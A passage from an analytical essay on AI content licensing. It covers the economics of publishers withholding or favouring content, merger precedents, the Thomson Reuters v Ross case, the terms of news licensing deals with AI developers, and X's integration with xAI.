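The rival may also learn the same facts elsewhere. Copyright covers the wording of a report but not the facts in it, so once a newspaper reveals that the mayor has resigned, other outlets can report the resignation too. This is consistent with experiments by Fan and colleagues, in which small models trained without material from any news publisher did no worse on questions about current affairs. A larger share of users would leave the rival if the owner withheld material that nobody else could reproduce from public facts, such as a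 long record of private conversations or the editorial notes in a specialist database.

An owner also can't recall copies that developers already have unless it sues successfully. An owner who wanted to harm a rival would therefore probably do more damage by blocking grounding than by refusing to sell old issues.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a dataset's value depends on what the buyer already holds. A developer with licences from ten national newspapers loses little when the eleventh refuses. They also describe public collections such as Common Crawl as a floor under the market, because a developer that can get something similar free will not pay much for the commercial version. Substitutes therefore reduce the fee an owner loses by refusing, but they also make refusal less effective because the rival can manage without the content.

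### What an owner gains by integrating

Companies integrate for many reasons besides harming rivals, and the best-known benefit is the removal of a double mark-up. Suppose an assistant would have 30 million subscribers if it were free and would lose a million for every dollar added to the monthly price, and that neither the publisher nor the developer has any running costs. If the publisher charges the developer a monthly fee per subscriber, its most profitable fee is $15. The developer adds its own margin and charges $22.50, at which 7.5 million people subscribe, and together the two companies earn about $169 million a month. A single company that owned both would charge $15, sign up 15 million subscribers and earn $225 million. The merger lowers the price and raises profits because each separate company ignores how its own mark-up reduces the other's sales.

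The example works only if the developer pays for each subscriber or each use. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, large licensing deals mostly involve fixed fees for access over a set period. Because such a fee doesn't change with the number of subscribers, it gives the developer no reason to raise its price, and integration has no double mark-up to remove. This standard defence of vertical mergers is therefore weaker for training data than for television, where distributors pay per subscriber. It would become stronger if developers commonly paid for each article they fetched.

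Integration has another advantage that is more specific to data. A buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, but examining it gives the buyer a chance to copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox, and they think it keeps buyers from telling good data from bad. The paradox disappears inside one company, where the developer's engineers can test the whole archive and drop whatever is useless without either side worrying about being cheated.

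Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, recounts another argument by Chicago school economists and lawyers against the fear of vertical mergers. A company with a monopoly on an essential input can collect the whole monopoly profit through the input's price, so taking over the next stage doesn't let it collect that profit again. If an archive were essential to every assistant, its owner could charge a very high fee and leave others to build the assistants.

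The argument fails if the owner can't charge such a fee, or fears that the buyer will threaten its main business. Barnett accepts a narrower version of the concern, in which a company uses integration or bundling to raise the cost of entry. A newcomer then has to enter both stages at once, which here would mean building a newsroom to launch an assistant. Barnett's example is Microsoft, which bundled its browser with Windows and made deals with distributors that made it harder for Netscape to reach users.

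### Favouring one's own sources

An owner that gives its own newspaper more weight loses no licence fee and needs no agreement from outside the company. The extra computing costs very little if the newspaper's archive is small. But the product may get worse, because training repeatedly on one outlet instead of a broad selection can raise a model's error, and an assistant that keeps citing one newspaper will sometimes pass over a better report.

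Suppose the owner's assistant has 10 million users worth $60 a year each, and 0.1% of them leave because its answers get slightly worse. The company loses $600,000 a year. If the favoured links bring its newspaper 10 million extra visits a year, favouring pays once a visit is worth more than 6 cents. This threshold is much lower than in the withholding case, and the company could probably meet it by favouring its newspaper only when the competing reports are about equally good. Users would then have little to complain about, but the other newspapers would still lose the visits.

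The gain to an owner from favouring its own newspaper is harder to see in training than in grounding. Users can't click through to training data, so giving the newspaper more weight there brings it no readers. An owner might still accept a loss to make the model reflect the newspaper's outlook, a motive that a calculation of profit alone would leave out.

### Comcast and NBCUniversal

Television offers the closest precedents, because distributors need channels somewhat as AI assistants need sources. In January 2011 the US Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let Comcast, then the country's largest cable company, take control of NBCUniversal, which owned the NBC network, a film studio and several cable channels. Both agencies concluded that Comcast would have reason to withhold NBCUniversal's programmes from competing distributors, or to charge them more.

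The authorities worried particularly about online video services, which were then small. Like the start-up in the calculation above, these services would have paid only a small fee, so NBCUniversal would have lost little revenue by refusing to supply them, while Comcast stood to keep cable subscribers who might otherwise have cancelled.

The authorities approved the deal with conditions. Comcast had to offer programmes to online services on terms comparable to those traditional distributors received, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over price. Comcast also had to give up its say in running Hulu, an online video service partly owned by NBCUniversal. The main conditions expired in 2018, after about seven years.

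Another condition dealt with self-preferencing. NBCUniversal owned the business news channel CNBC, and its competitor Bloomberg feared that Comcast would give Bloomberg Television a high channel number, where few viewers would find it. The FCC required Comcast to include independent news channels wherever it grouped news channels together. Bloomberg filed a complaint in 2011 over what counted as a group. The FCC's staff ruled largely in its favour in 2012, and the commissioners upheld the main part of that ruling in 2013. The dispute took more than two years even though any Comcast subscriber could see where each channel was. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a source's mixture weight in training data.

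### AT&T and Time Warner

In 2016 AT&T, which owned the satellite television distributor DirecTV, agreed to buy Time Warner. Time Warner owned HBO and, through its Turner division, CNN, TNT and TBS. The Justice Department sued to stop the merger in November 2017. It argued that the mere possibility of a blackout, in which Turner withheld its channels from a distributor, would let Turner charge more. It did not argue that AT&T would take CNN away from other distributors for good, and its economist, Carl Shapiro of the University of California, Berkeley, accepted that a long blackout would lose money.

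The reasoning comes from the theory of bargaining, and the invented newspaper can illustrate it. Suppose the newspaper's articles are worth $100 million a year to the rival assistant. When the newspaper is independent, it gets nothing from this buyer if the talks fail, so two equally strong bargainers split the $100 million and the fee is $50 million. Now the owner of the other assistant buys the newspaper. If the talks fail, the owner gains $7.2 million from users who switch. It won't accept less than that, so the two sides split only the remaining $92.8 million:

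**fee = (value to the buyer + what the seller gets if talks fail) ÷ 2 = ($100 million + $7.2 million) ÷ 2 = $53.6 million**

The fee rises by $3.6 million although nobody has withheld anything. The owner can therefore gain from its power over the newspaper, which the first calculation seemed to rule out. A threat to withhold can improve the owner's terms even when it would be too costly to carry out for long, at least if the buyer believes the talks might fail.

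Shapiro's model predicted that rival distributors would pay an extra $587 million a year for Turner's channels, and that AT&T would save $352 million by removing the double mark-up. After allowing for both, he estimated that the average subscriber's bill would rise by 27 cents a month.

A week after the lawsuit was filed, Turner undermined the model by offering about a thousand distributors a contractual right to take price disputes to arbitration for seven years. Each side would name a price, the arbitrator would have to pick one of the two, and the distributor would keep the channels in the meantime. In the invented case, such an offer would mean that failed talks no longer drove any users away from the rival, so the formula would no longer include the $7.2 million.

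Judge Richard Leon rejected the government's case in June 2018 after a six-week trial. He found the model's inputs unreliable, including its estimates of how many subscribers would leave over a blackout and how many of those would choose DirecTV. He also relied on AT&T's evidence that earlier mergers of this type, including Comcast's, had not raised programme prices. Comcast's example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2011 conditions were in force at the time and may be why prices did not rise. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision in February 2019, giving considerable weight to the government's failure to adapt its model to the arbitration offer. Barnett notes that the appeals court required the government to show, from the specific facts, that the merger was likely to harm competition.

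The courts found that the government had not proved the bargaining theory in this case, partly because AT&T had offered arbitration after the lawsuit began, but they did not reject the theory itself. The offer covered Turner's channels but not HBO. Dish, DirecTV's satellite competitor, lost HBO in November 2018 and did not get it back until 2021. Each company blamed the other. The blackout was HBO's first in more than forty years of business, but one dispute isn't enough to establish whether the merger caused it.

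The government's numbers would be even harder to estimate for AI. Economists can use past television blackouts to work out how many viewers leave. A blackout also removes the whole channel at once, while a model keeps what it learned from a publisher before the licence ended.

### Thomson Reuters and Ross

One case does concern training data directly. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database that many American lawyers use. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine able to answer lawyers' questions in plain language. According to Sookman (2025), in *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*, Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

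Thomson Reuters owned the headnotes and used them to train its own AI search function, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). It also risked losing Westlaw customers to Ross. Ross advertised against Westlaw, its executives hoped lawyers would use it as a replacement, and some law firms did switch. A start-up's licence fee would have been small next to Westlaw's subscription revenue, so refusing Ross a licence made commercial sense even if the headnotes gave Ross only a modest advantage.

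Ross then got the material indirectly, by buying about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, which LegalEase's writers graded from great to irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. LegalEase's guide told them not to simply paste the headnotes in, according to the trial court's 2025 opinion in the District of Delaware. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service in early 2021, citing the cost of the case.

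Ross also brought an antitrust claim against Thomson Reuters. It claimed that lawyers wanted Westlaw's database of court opinions on its own, but that Thomson Reuters sold it only with Westlaw's search tools. LawNext's *Federal Court Dismisses Ross Intelligence's Remaining Antitrust Claim Against Thomson Reuters* (2024) reported that the judge found too little evidence for this claim to go to trial (Bibas, 2024). The ruling concerned the bundle, so it did not decide whether a dominant owner of information must ever license it to a rival. American courts seldom impose such a duty.

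Bibas first left most of the copyright dispute for a jury, then changed his mind. In February 2025 he held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Venable's *Judge Rejects Fair Use Defense in Thomson Reuters' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) quotes his view that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" to count as harm. On that reasoning, an owner can refuse to sell training data to a rival and still claim the lost market for that data as harm.

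The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the result on 29 September 2026. Its reasoning on market harm was more conventional. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court concluded that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw in Westlaw's own market. Ross had argued that its users never saw a headnote, but the court replied that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. The court also said that "ease is not a justification for copying" and noted that Ross could have written its own questions from about ten million free court opinions.

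Ross therefore had a substitute for the withheld source, though it was slower and presumably more expensive. This fits the small-fee case, in which an owner may profit from withholding something its rival could do without. However, Ross closed because of the cost of the lawsuit. Without a lawsuit, the refusal would have achieved little, because Ross had found a way around it.

Ross asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had repeatedly "asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused on 2 December 2026 and that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Supreme Court accepts only a small fraction of such requests.

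The Ross decision may not apply to chatbots, because Ross's system only returned passages from court opinions and wrote nothing of its own. In June 2025 two trial judges in California each ruled, on the particular facts, that training generative models on books was fair use. A publisher's power to withhold its work depends heavily on how higher courts resolve this question. If training without permission is lawful, a publisher's refusal stops only developers that cannot obtain a copy.

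### Will data deals concentrate the market?

Peukert expects licensing to leave fewer AI developers and fewer large publishers, even if nobody withholds content. Negotiating, auditing and integrating a large content deal has fixed costs, which are easier to bear for a company with more users. In the invented case, a $50 million licence costs the rival $2.50 for each of its 20 million users, but it would cost a start-up with a million users $50 each, most of the $60 that a user brings in. Once one developer pulls ahead, its users supply more data that improve its product, making it harder for newcomers to catch up. Peukert thinks small publishers lose too, because developers negotiate only with the largest.

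A publisher would have good reason to offer the start-up a lower price, because supplying one more developer costs almost nothing and $2 million is better than no sale. Peukert's prediction therefore depends on whether publishers bother with small customers and on costs that are no lower for a small buyer, such as lawyers' time and technical work. Nobody has measured these legal and technical costs across enough deals to show whether the prediction is right.

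Radsch sees less danger in individual licences than in the combination of sources a large company controls. A company such as Google has its own users' data, licensed articles, text copied from the web and material that its models generate, and it can use each to improve the others. Radsch argues that an authority that examines one product or deal at a time would miss this. But Radsch also reports an unresolved debate about whether such advantages last, since each additional batch of data may help less than the one before.

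Barnett sees little basis yet for antitrust intervention. He argues that no company is the only supplier of any component of generative AI, and that leaders in digital markets have lost their lead before, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared. His main example is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which regulators in several countries examined because it looked exclusive. OpenAI had agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. In January 2025 the companies replaced this with a right of first refusal for Microsoft, which they removed in October 2025. Barnett argues that Microsoft's money and computers helped a new competitor enter the market.

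This is good evidence about computing and capital, but weaker evidence about content. Barnett's list of the components of generative AI runs from chips to applications but omits news and other published material. Computing power is much the same whoever sells it, so OpenAI could turn to Oracle or Google, whereas a developer that loses access to the only detailed record of a city's politics has no other supplier. Barnett's confidence seems justified for most national news in English, which has many substitutes. It seems less justified for specialist databases, small languages and large social networks.

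Barnett sees a different market failure in AI, which is that developers have taken copyrighted work without paying for it. He wants courts or legislatures to enforce copyright more strongly and expects licensing markets to follow. Stronger copyright would get publishers paid, but it would also make a refusal like Thomson Reuters's more effective, because a rival could no longer take the text from the open web. Peukert would avoid this second effect through a statutory licence that lets every developer use the content for a regulated fee, so owners would be paid but could not refuse.

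## What do publishers' licences give AI developers?

Most publishers that sell to AI developers share no owner with them, so a contract determines what the developer may do with the articles. These contracts are confidential, so outsiders rely on the companies' announcements, a few remarks to investors and staff, and leaks to the trade press. These sources often leave it unclear whether the developer may train on the articles.

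### The rights on sale

A publisher can sell an AI developer separate permissions to train a model on its articles, to retrieve them as sources for the model's answers, and to display extracts to users. Copyright covers an article's wording, so the developer needs permission or a legal exception to display extracts.

The contract also specifies whether the publisher delivers its archive, a feed of new articles or both. Archives are most useful for training and feeds for grounding, but each can serve the other purpose. The magazine *Time* gave OpenAI its 101-year archive to help ChatGPT answer questions, and a developer could store articles from a feed and train on them later if the contract allowed.

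Some publishers have licensed their work to an AI developer for one use but not another. According to Press Gazette, a British trade magazine that keeps a running list of deals, the Associated Press (AP) licensed its archive back to 1985 to OpenAI in July 2023 for training, while the two were still discussing other uses. In May 2025, *Le Monde* let Perplexity, an AI search company, use its articles in answers but not for training. It had allowed OpenAI to do both a year earlier.

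### Axel Springer and News Corp

The German publisher Axel Springer sold OpenAI a licence to its content in December 2023. In *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), the companies announced that ChatGPT users would get summaries of selected articles from *Politico*, *Business Insider*, *Bild* and *Welt*, including paywalled articles, with attribution and links. They also said that OpenAI would use Axel Springer's content for "advancing the training" of its models. The deal therefore covers training, grounding and display. The companies did not say how much text OpenAI could train on, or whether it must leave that text out of new models once the contract ends.

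In an interview with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2024), Axel Springer described the deal as the first time an AI company had paid a media company "for the use of recent content". Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list that a public relations website compiled mostly from press reports, puts the fee at about $13 million a year for three years. If that is right, the contract runs out in December 2026 unless the companies renew it.

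News Corp and OpenAI announced their deal five months after the Axel Springer deal, in vaguer terms. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) states that OpenAI may display News Corp's journalism in response to users' questions and use it "to enhance its products". OpenAI gets current and archived articles from *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *The Australian* and many other titles, but nothing from News Corp's other businesses, which include the book publisher HarperCollins. The announcement does not mention training, and "enhance" could mean training, fine-tuning, testing or improving search results. Press Gazette took it to include use in OpenAI's models, which is plausible because the deal includes archived articles, but neither company said so.

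*The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, valued the deal at more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, nearly four times Axel Springer's reported fee. Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing deals and once ran a magazine company's licensing business, said in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that such income is close to pure profit, and that News Corp's fee may exceed what most of its publications earn. That much money gives a publisher a strong reason not to withhold its articles.

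### Amazon, Meta and Anthropic

Amazon's May 2025 deal with *The New York Times* lets it train its own models on articles from the *Times*, its cooking site and *The Athletic*. Amazon may also display summaries and short excerpts in products such as the voice assistant Alexa. It pays a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, a little under 1% of the New York Times Company's 2024 revenue. The deal excludes Wirecutter, the *Times*' product-review site. Asked why, a spokesperson told Axios only that Wirecutter and Amazon had "a longstanding relationship" (*NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon*, 2025).

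Reach, which publishes the *Mirror*, the *Express* and many British regional papers, agreed in March 2026 to let Amazon use its content for Alexa's answers and for Amazon's Nova models. Amazon pays according to use instead of a flat fee. Reach's chief executive, Piers North, told staff that this gave the company more control and visibility, according to Press Gazette. The companies have not explained how they measure use. Counting the articles that Alexa fetches is simple, but there is no obvious way to measure the use of an article in training Nova.

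The form of payment could affect which sources an assistant uses. Under a fixed fee, the developer pays nothing extra for each citation. But if, for example, it owed a newspaper two cents each time it used an article, it would save $20,000 over a million answers by using equally good free articles instead. A usage fee thus gives the developer a reason to cite the publisher less, even though the publisher would want more citations. Nobody has published a test of whether developers respond to this incentive.

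Meta agreed in March 2026 to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years. The deal lets Meta's AI tools use archived articles from News Corp's American and British titles and retrieve new ones. Everything-PR also lists model training among the uses. Reports differ on whether Meta's earlier deals, made with CNN, Fox News, *USA Today* and others in December 2025, cover training. Press Gazette describes them as a way to add real-time content to Meta's assistant. Davies (2026) writes in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Meta wanted to incorporate the content into its Llama model, which sounds more like training.

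Even less is public about Meta's contract with Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*. Two people told Davies that the departing chief executive, Roger Lynch, had disclosed it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people. The two sources described it as a multi-year licence, but the fee and the permitted uses are unknown. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, told Davies that product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. If so, Meta may want the content more for grounding than for training, but that is a guess based on its business plans.

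Anthropic appears to have bought a much narrower licence from the AP. On 3 November 2026, the night of the American midterm elections, its assistant Claude answered questions about polling with up-to-the-minute data credited to the AP. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) recounts an Adweek report that Anthropic and the AP had signed a licence shortly before. Adweek relied on two unnamed people, and neither company has confirmed the deal. Adweek did not report that the licence covered the AP's archive, so there is no sign that Anthropic is allowed to train on it.

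| Licence | Use described | Does it include training? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer and OpenAI, 2023 | Summaries with links, including paid articles | Yes | About $13 million a year, reported |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Display, and "to enhance its products" | Unclear | More than $250 million over five years, reported |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | Summaries and short excerpts | Yes | $20–25 million a year, reported |
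| Reach and Amazon, 2026 | Alexa's answers and Nova models | Unclear | By use |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Archived and new articles in Meta's AI tools | Yes, according to Everything-PR | Up to $50 million a year, reported |
| Condé Nast and Meta, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AP and Anthropic, 2026, unconfirmed | Election data in Claude's answers | No sign of it | Unknown |

### Disney's licence and stake

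In December 2025, Disney agreed to a three-year licence letting users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, make short videos with any of more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. The licence excluded actors' likenesses and voices. Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, said OpenAI would have exclusive use of the characters for about the first year. As part of the deal, Disney also agreed to buy $1 billion of OpenAI shares, with an option to buy more.

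Disney's licence to OpenAI covered what users could generate, which is a different permission from the three that newspapers sell. A $1 billion investment would have given Disney about 0.2% of OpenAI, which investors had valued at $500 billion in October 2025. With a stake that small, Disney would have gained almost nothing from weakening OpenAI's rivals. If Disney had any reason to turn other developers away, it came from the exclusivity clause and whatever OpenAI gave in return.

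The deal failed before Disney had invested any money. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, the main product the licence covered.

DMG Media, owner of the *Daily Mail*, invested in the AI search company ProRata in November 2024 and gave ProRata access to its content, including its archives. ProRata also has agreements with many of DMG's competitors, so the investment did not give DMG exclusive treatment.

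### How many deals, and with whom

Counts of the deals vary by source. Kelly had logged 99 by September 2026, including some with companies outside the news business, such as Yelp. Press Gazette listed 41 entries at the end of May 2026, 17 of them with OpenAI, although an entry may cover one publisher or several hundred titles. Everything-PR listed 45 in late November, but it omits OpenAI's deals with *Time* and the British magazine company Future. Only about one in five of its entries has a dollar figure. Any average fee calculated from these lists would mostly reflect a handful of large publishers.

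Neither of the two published lists describes a news licence as exclusive, which agrees with Radsch's finding that exclusivity is extremely rare. The publishers' later sales are better evidence. News Corp has sold licences to OpenAI, Meta and Apple, *Le Monde* to OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, and the AP to OpenAI and Google before its reported deal with Anthropic. These publishers can't have promised any one developer complete exclusivity, but they might still have promised something narrower, such as a head start with new articles or sole use of one database.

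Large publishers dominate both lists. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. OpenAI's record fits this only loosely. It has signed many American publishers. In France, it already had a deal with *Le Monde* when it signed Groupe Figaro and the media division of LVMH, the luxury-goods group that owns *Les Echos* and *Le Parisien*, in November 2026. But its first deal in a country tends to be with a big national publisher.

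Small publishers have fewer ways to get a licensing deal. Kelly thinks the largest publishers have lawyers, the smallest mainly want readers to find them, and those in the middle have neither advantage. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the vast majority of news publishers can't afford a formal deal or a lawsuit. One exception is Village Media, a Canadian publisher of local news sites. It signed with OpenAI in September 2026 and, according to Everything-PR, receives funding, technical support and credits for OpenAI's services in exchange for citation in ChatGPT.

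According to unconfirmed reports, OpenAI has also paid publishers outside the United States and Europe much less. Its first Indian deals, in September 2026, were reportedly worth about $5 million a year to the owner of *The Times of India* and about $3 million to the Indian Express group. Neither list names an African publisher. In Denmark, where nearly the whole news industry bargains through a single organisation, no publisher has a deal with OpenAI.

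A publisher's articles may be in the training data even if the publisher hasn't licensed them. Karen Rønde, who heads the Danish organisation, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on Danish journalism but refuses to pay for it. The organisation is suing, and alleges that the training continued until at least the summer of 2024. The lack of a licence is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a publisher's articles. It is better evidence that the articles aren't used for grounding, because a publisher without a contract can more easily block the fetching of its new articles.

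AI developers may offer little for text they can already reach. In 2024, the British parenting forum Mumsnet proposed to license more than six billion words of discussion to OpenAI. According to Mumsnet's founder, Justine Roberts, OpenAI replied that it was more interested in datasets "not easily accessible online". Paywalled archives and unpublished material should therefore sell for more than open websites, even when the websites are larger.

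### Have deals moved from training to grounding?

Kelly told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of deals. This suggests a shift away from training, but the two figures measure different things. A licence can permit training while emphasising grounding, so the share of deals that permit training may have fallen by less than the figures seem to imply.

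The companies' public descriptions changed earlier than one would expect from Kelly's account. The table below groups OpenAI's deals with news and magazine publishers by what Press Gazette reported about training.

| Period | Publishers signed | Training included | Training likely or unclear | Training not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| January to May 2024 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
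| June to December 2024 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Dotdash Meredith, the publisher of *People*, was the last publisher in the table to clearly agree to AI training, on 7 May 2024. It is unclear whether the *Financial Times* and News Corp agreed to it. Descriptions of the deals after May 2024 cover summaries, extracts and links in ChatGPT. OpenAI described its newest French deals similarly. It promised summaries and excerpts of *Le Figaro*'s current and archived articles, with links to the originals, and in its announcement with LVMH it spoke of making the group's journalism more accessible.

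A contract may allow training even if the table lists training as "not mentioned". The two publishers from early 2024 in that column are Vox Media and *The Atlantic*. The Verge, which Vox Media owns, reported in May 2024 that both publishers' licences allowed OpenAI to train on their articles. If some of the later contracts are similar, the table overstates the change and Kelly's higher figure for 2024 may well be right.

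OpenAI also has a legal reason to avoid publicly calling its deals training licences. When courts assess fair use, they consider whether copying harms a market for the work. Each deal that OpenAI describes as a training licence gives publishers an example of such a market to cite in their lawsuits. This could explain part of the change in wording even if the contracts stayed the same, though no published document shows that it does.

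Other developers kept buying training rights. Amazon's licence from the *Times* came a year after OpenAI's last openly described training licence, and Meta licensed News Corp's archive in 2026. Grounding has become more prominent in the deals that companies announce, but many of those deals also cover training.

### Promises of better placement

A licence could also promise that an assistant will show a partner's articles ahead of others. The most explicit account comes from slides that Adweek obtained in May 2024. They described a "Preferred Publisher Program" in which OpenAI offered selected publishers priority placement in chats, more prominent links and a fuller display of their brand. OpenAI would pay a guaranteed amount for access to a publisher's content and a variable amount that depended on how many users engaged with it. OpenAI replied that its confidential documents were for discussion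 only and that Adweek's article contained mischaracterisations and outdated information, but did not specify which parts were wrong.

No published contract shows whether OpenAI ever agreed to these terms. Publishers have described their deals in softer terms. *The Atlantic* said its deal, also signed in May 2024, would make its reporting "more discoverable" and give it a voice in how OpenAI's products present news, according to Press Gazette. Axel Springer told the EBU that its partnership would make its journalism more visible. When LVMH's titles signed in November 2026, Blick's *Les médias de LVMH signent un accord avec OpenAI* (2026) carried a news agency report that ChatGPT would feature their content ("mis en avant"), but the companies themselves promised only to make it more accessible.

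A licence can raise a publisher's share of ChatGPT's citations even if the software treats every available article alike. For example, a newspaper that has been blocking ChatGPT's search crawler can be cited for the first time once it grants access under a licence. To detect favouritism, researchers would have to compare partners with similar publishers whose articles are equally available, since the companies' statements cannot establish whether it exists.

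Some AI products use only licensed sources. Microsoft said in October 2024 that Copilot Daily, a spoken summary of news and weather, would "only pull from authorised content sources", and named Reuters, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, Hearst Magazines and the *USA Today* network as partners. ProRata also promises that its search engine, Gist, answers only from licensed content. An unlicensed local paper can't appear in such products, however good its report is. Microsoft and ProRata also avoid using unlicensed work this way, as many publishers have asked AI companies to do.

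### What copyright law lets a publisher demand

A developer has two main reasons to pay. The licence may provide something it can't get otherwise, such as a live feed, and it may remove the risk of losing a lawsuit. Its highest sensible offer is roughly

**value of the extra access + chance of losing in court × likely damages + legal costs avoided**

Suppose a newspaper's feed is worth $5 million to a developer, and the newspaper has a 20% chance of winning $100 million in a lawsuit over past training. Leaving legal costs aside, the developer would pay up to $25 million for the feed and a promise not to sue. If an appeals court ruling then cut the newspaper's chance of winning to 2%, the limit would fall to $7 million. A publisher whose articles are free to read and already in the training data depends on the value of its promise not to sue, and therefore on how courts rule.

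American courts have so far given publishers mixed support. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic to pay €1.3bn in biggest copyright settlement on record*, 2026).

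The settlement resolved claims about how Anthropic had obtained and kept the books. It gave Anthropic no licence to train on them in future, so the sum paid is not a price for training. A newspaper whose articles were crawled from the open web has a weaker case than an author whose book came from a pirate site. The newspaper might do better if it could prove that the developer had got around a paywall.

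A newspaper also cannot just multiply $3,000 by the number of its articles. American law allows fixed damages of at least $750 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, but only if the owner registered the work in time. The law also counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, and courts differ on how this applies to parts that were published separately. A daily newspaper with 100 articles in each issue would claim about $1.1 million for a year's output at $3,000 per issue, or about $110 million at $3,000 per article. A publisher's bargaining power can therefore depend on how it registered its articles years ago.

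Courts also disagree about whether losing licence fees counts as harm. Alsup and Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided the other Californian case, both refused to count the loss of fees for training itself. Chhabria thought the argument circular, because there is a fee to lose only if the law requires developers to pay. In the Ross case, however, Judge Bibas held that an effect on a potential market for training data was enough. Each new licence will strengthen other publishers' claims if more courts follow Bibas, but will make little difference to them if courts follow the Californian judges.

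Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm, but he thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with competing works. News publishers may find such harm easier to show for grounding, because an answer based on this morning's report can replace a visit to the newspaper's site. A group that includes *The Atlantic*, *The Guardian* and the *Toronto Star* won the first round of a case against the developer Cohere over both training and answers, according to Press Gazette. But the limits of copyright still help developers. "You can't copyright facts," a Perplexity spokesperson replied when CNN sued the company in May 2026.

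The law differs elsewhere, which affects what publishers can ask for. European Union rules allow companies to copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out, so a publisher that never opted out has a weak claim to payment. The Danish organisation argues that its members could not opt out until Denmark introduced the exception in 2023, which would mean that companies had no permission for earlier copying. In Britain, Getty Images withdrew its claim over training during its trial against Stability AI, and the court's November 2025 judgment largely favoured the developer. In Japan, the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* is asking Perplexity for ¥16,500 (about £83) for each of 119,467 articles that it says the company copied to produce answers.

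Publishers often sue one developer while licensing content to another. Everything-PR lists News Corp, *The New York Times*, CNN, Reddit and the owner of *USA Today* among those that do both. A lawsuit can also end in a licence. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025 and settled in May 2026, when it gave ChatGPT real-time access to its journalism and received access to OpenAI's tools. The payment, if there was one, is not public.

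This strategy is expensive. The *Times* recently reported $4 million in AI litigation costs, according to Ehsan, more than the reported annual fee in the Indian Express deal. Smaller publishers can share the cost, as more than 30 American local publishers with about 400 titles did when they sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2026, but a single local paper can hardly make a credible threat. Kelly expects OpenAI to settle with the *Times* before OpenAI goes public, on terms that would let the *Times* sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT's answers, so that part of its income would depend on how often ChatGPT shows the newspaper's work.

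## What changed when X and xAI came under one owner?

xAI's purchase of X in March 2025 changed less than a merger of two independent companies would have. Elon Musk had owned X, then called Twitter, since October 2022 and founded xAI the following year, so the two firms already had a common owner. When xAI released its assistant Grok in November 2023, it already had live access to posts on X, and Musk said that X's investors would own a quarter of xAI. The 2025 deal was an exchange of shares that valued X at $33 billion after debt and xAI at $80 billion, according to Fortune. Bensinger, in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, suggested that it could make Grok easier to train, but Grok had that advantage before.

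Comparing X's policies before and after March 2025 therefore can't isolate the merger's effect. The order of events is more informative.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Musk suspends OpenAI's access to Twitter's data |
| 29 March 2023 | Twitter announces new paid plans for outside access |
| 29 September 2023 | X's privacy policy allows it to train AI on users' information |
| 15 November 2024 | X's terms of service explicitly license posts for AI training |
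| 28 March 2025 | xAI buys X |
| 4 June 2025 | X bans outside developers from training large models on its content |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI, and X with it |

### Fees, terms and the ban

OpenAI was the first AI developer known to have lost access to Twitter's data. Musk wrote in December 2022 that he had just learned of OpenAI's access to Twitter's database for training and had paused it. *The New York Times* later reported that OpenAI had been paying about $2 million a year, which Musk considered too little. He had no AI company of his own to protect at the time. Either a dispute over price or his quarrel with OpenAI, which he had co-founded, would explain the decision.

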